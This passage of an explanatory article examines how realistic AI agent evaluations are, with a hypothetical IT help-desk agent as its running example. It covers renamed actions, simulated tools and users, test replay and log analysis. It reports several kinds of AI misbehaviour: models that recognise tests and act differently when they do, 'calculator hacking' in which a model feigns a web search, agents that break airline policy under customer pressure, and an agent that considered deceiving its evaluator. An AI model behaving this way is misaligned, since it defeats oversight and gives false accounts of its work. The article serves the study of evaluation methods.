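|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentLM-70B (trained on recordings) | WebShop, AgentBench | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | WebShop, AgentBench | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | WebShop, AgentBench | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
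| Gemma 3 4B, before training | ALFWorld, AgentGym | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after training | ALFWorld, AgentGym | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | WebShop, AgentGym | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | WebShop, AgentGym | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

Training quadrupled Gemma's score, but almost all of the gain disappeared when the actions were renamed. In one WebShop run, a trained agent kept writing "click" after the environment had replied that only "find" and "press" were valid. Qwen3-14B kept most of its large gain, so it had evidently also learned a good deal about shopping. A drop after renaming does not prove that an agent memorised the old names. GPT-5 mini's score also collapsed when the names were symbols, even though the team had not given it this training.

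Gu and colleagues also let agents choose between the old name and a synonym for the same action. For each task k, they counted how often the agent used the original name, nₖ, and the synonym, mₖ. *Interface reliance* is the geometric mean over K tasks of (nₖ + 1) / (mₖ + 1):

IR = exp{ (1/K) Σₖ log[(nₖ + 1) / (mₖ + 1)] }.

If an agent uses the old name seven times and the synonym once in one task, the ratio is (7 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 4. If it uses each name three times in a second task, the ratio is 1, and the IR over both tasks is √(4 × 1) = 2. A value of 1 means no preference between the two names.

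This measure can fail to predict the drop in score. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, AgentLM-70B had an IR of 9.9 but lost only 5 to 15 points after the renaming. On WebShop its IR was 0.93, yet it failed almost completely without the old names. An evaluator therefore needs to run the renamed test as well as calculate the ratio.

An agent's reliance on familiar function names does the IT company no harm while the company's tools stay the same. It becomes a problem when a vendor renames a function, or when a company with different software uses the score to choose an agent.

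### Language models in place of software

The company could avoid copying its ticketing software by having a language model invent the tools' replies. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) tested how accurately models can do this. The researchers gave seven models the full state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and every change to the state. They ran the actual code to get the correct answers for all 400 samples.

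The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time, depending on the model, when it changed something. Their replies were often correct even when the predicted state was wrong. On calls that changed something, GPT-5.4 gave the exact reply 75.7% of the time and the correct new state 22.7% of the time. An agent cannot notice such an error when it happens. A later lookup may contradict the earlier reply, and a grader that compares states may fail the agent for the simulator's mistake.

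The scoring was strict, since one wrong field made the whole state count as wrong, and some fields held clock times that no model could have predicted. The models also ran with reasoning switched off. But the test was easier than normal use, where a simulator often has to work out the current state from the conversation. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for the job, but it predicted the state correctly in only 45.3% of all samples, compared with 42.3% for the best general model. The IT company would do better to run a copy of its real software and use language models only to simulate what people write.

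### Language models in place of people

Agents can succeed more often with simulated users than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench. They then had 31 language models play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent in every case. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

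The simulators were too helpful. They gave more specific details at once than people did and rarely complained when something went wrong. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages but 1.0% of GPT-4o's, while polite messages made up 15.3% of people's and 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

This is hard to correct with instructions. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on real conversations may help. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, assistants appear to perform substantially worse with simulators trained this way. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The four specialised simulators in the tau-bench study all produced lower success rates than human users did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute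 to the simulators' trouble following the role-playing instructions.

The people in that study also judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that a pass-or-fail check misses much of what users care about, such as a correct refusal. However, the participants couldn't see the database, so some of them probably believed false claims of success.

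An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points between simulators. Simulated users made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and challenging ones too hard. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, which would matter to a company with staff in several countries.

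Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents keep the same ranking. The IT company could ask its own employees to do this.

### Can the agent tell that it is in a test?

Unrealistic details can also show the agent that it is being tested. A real help desk rarely gets a ticket from "Test User 1", and real employees don't answer within a tenth of a second. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its score may not reflect how it behaves in real use.

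In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. AUROC here is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, but they used different transcripts.

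These measurements depend on which transcripts are used. In one of the team's experiments, all the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a different mix of transcript authors can change which model seems most aware. The results also depend on how the question is worded, so Li and colleagues choose the best questions for each model separately.

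A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple probes of internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied.

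Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts on bad intentions. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal for being tested. This is direct evidence that awareness affects behaviour, although changing a model's internal activity may alter its behaviour in other ways too.

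The IT company can mix transcripts of test tickets with real ones, ask the model which are tests, and remove the details that reveal them. To find out whether recognizing a test affects the agent's score, it can run the same tickets with and without obvious signs of testing and compare what the agent does.

### Replaying real conversations

Another way to make a test realistic is to start from real usage. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI in four steps:

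1. They took conversations that users had had with an earlier model and removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. They had the new model write the next reply.
4. A grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team compared the rates with those measured after the new model's release.

The replayed conversations looked much more like real use to GPT-5.2 than conventional evaluations did. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from every group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The model's reasoning in conventional evaluations suggested that it relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

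When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the method had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The predicted rates were less reliable, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

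Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This is good evidence that matching the interface matters even when the conversations are real.

Tools make replay harder because the new model may call a tool that the old one never used, and letting an untested agent act on live systems would be dangerous. For coding agents, the team had a second model simulate the tools' replies. A third model then tried to tell each simulated run from the real one. It mistook the basic simulator's run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original run, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool replies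 and read-only network access. Unlike the models in EnvSimBench, this simulator could run many commands on the actual files. The comparison shows that its replies looked real, which is weaker evidence than showing they were correct.

Privacy also restricts the use of real data. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments, so their results cover only a filtered part of ChatGPT's use. Support tickets contain names, device details and sometimes passwords. The IT company would have to replace these with realistic substitutes, because a ticket full of "[REDACTED]" markers might show the agent that it is being tested.

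Researchers outside OpenAI cannot repeat the main experiment because the conversations are private. The team tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but in 63.9% of comparisons the method still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

Replay can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

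### Reading the logs

Even with a well-matched interface, the same score can have different causes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argued in May that evaluators have to read the record of what an agent received, thought and did. (An evaluator's log of this kind is much fuller than the event log an agent may see while it works.)

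Their main example is the airline part of tau-bench, which they examined with 13 models. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine required a solution that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed these tasks, the average chance of succeeding in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies a rate of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding errors that lower scores than errors that let agents pass too easily.

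In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. In the logs of these tasks, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were roughly equal.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need logs because even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. Much of their own evidence partly supports the opposing view, that proper benchmark design would make logs unnecessary. Better design would have prevented the faulty tasks, and a grader could count improper refunds without reading any conversation. But the logs revealed these problems, so reading them is part of how designers improve a benchmark. Logs can also show things that the final state doesn't, for example that an agent considered deceiving the evaluator and then decided to answer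 honestly.

Reading many logs means using language models as judges, and the judges in Advani's tests missed most false successes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing a precise rule for each behaviour and checking it against human labels on transcripts not used to write it. They admit that log analysis is imperfect and takes time and money, but argue that reading a few logs closely is more informative than running the agent more times.

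### The case for artificial tests

A more realistic test is not always better, because its results can be harder to check. An artificial environment can give the designer exact answers to check against, as in EnvSimBench, or known probabilities for calculating a reference policy, as in STOCKTAKE. A real support ticket may have several reasonable resolutions, and nobody may know whether the employee's problem came back.

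Artificial tests also allow controlled comparisons. Two agents can face the same outage at the same moment, and a researcher can repeat the outage with one channel changed. In live use, the agents would encounter different employees and faults. A designer can also make a dangerous but rare event happen in every run.

A public benchmark also has no single deployment to copy. One company may let its agent read the audit log while another forbids it, and both may later change their rules. A benchmark that matched the first company could mislead the second, so its designers would do better to offer several documented settings and publish a score for each. A company choosing an agent for its own help desk has one deployment to match and should match it closely, but it can still use artificial tests to find out why an agent fails.

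### What to disclose

Readers need to know what the agent saw to judge how far a result applies to their own systems. The table lists what a report should disclose, with invented entries for the IT support agent.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Model version, reasoning setting and full prompt; private reasoning kept; older messages summarised after 100,000 tokens |
| Access | Staff directory read-only, no audit log; names and descriptions of all tools attached |
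| Timing | Resets take effect within 10 minutes; the clock runs while the agent thinks; notifications for reopened tickets only |
| Errors | Silent failures in 3% of tickets; success rate 62% without them and 20% with them |
| Score | The agent sees no rating or verdict |
| Substitutes | Copy of the real ticketing software; a named language model plays the employees; real staff repeated 60 tickets |
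| Recognisability | The model labelled 70% of test tickets and 10% of real tickets as tests |
| Effect of each change | Audit log: +11 points, give or take 7; full history: +1 point, within the margin of error; 350 runs per version |
| Logs | Available to outside evaluators on request, with names replaced |

The row on the effect of each change is especially useful to readers whose systems differ. If a company's system is similar except that its agent can read the audit log, the company should expect a success rate closer to 72% than to 61%.
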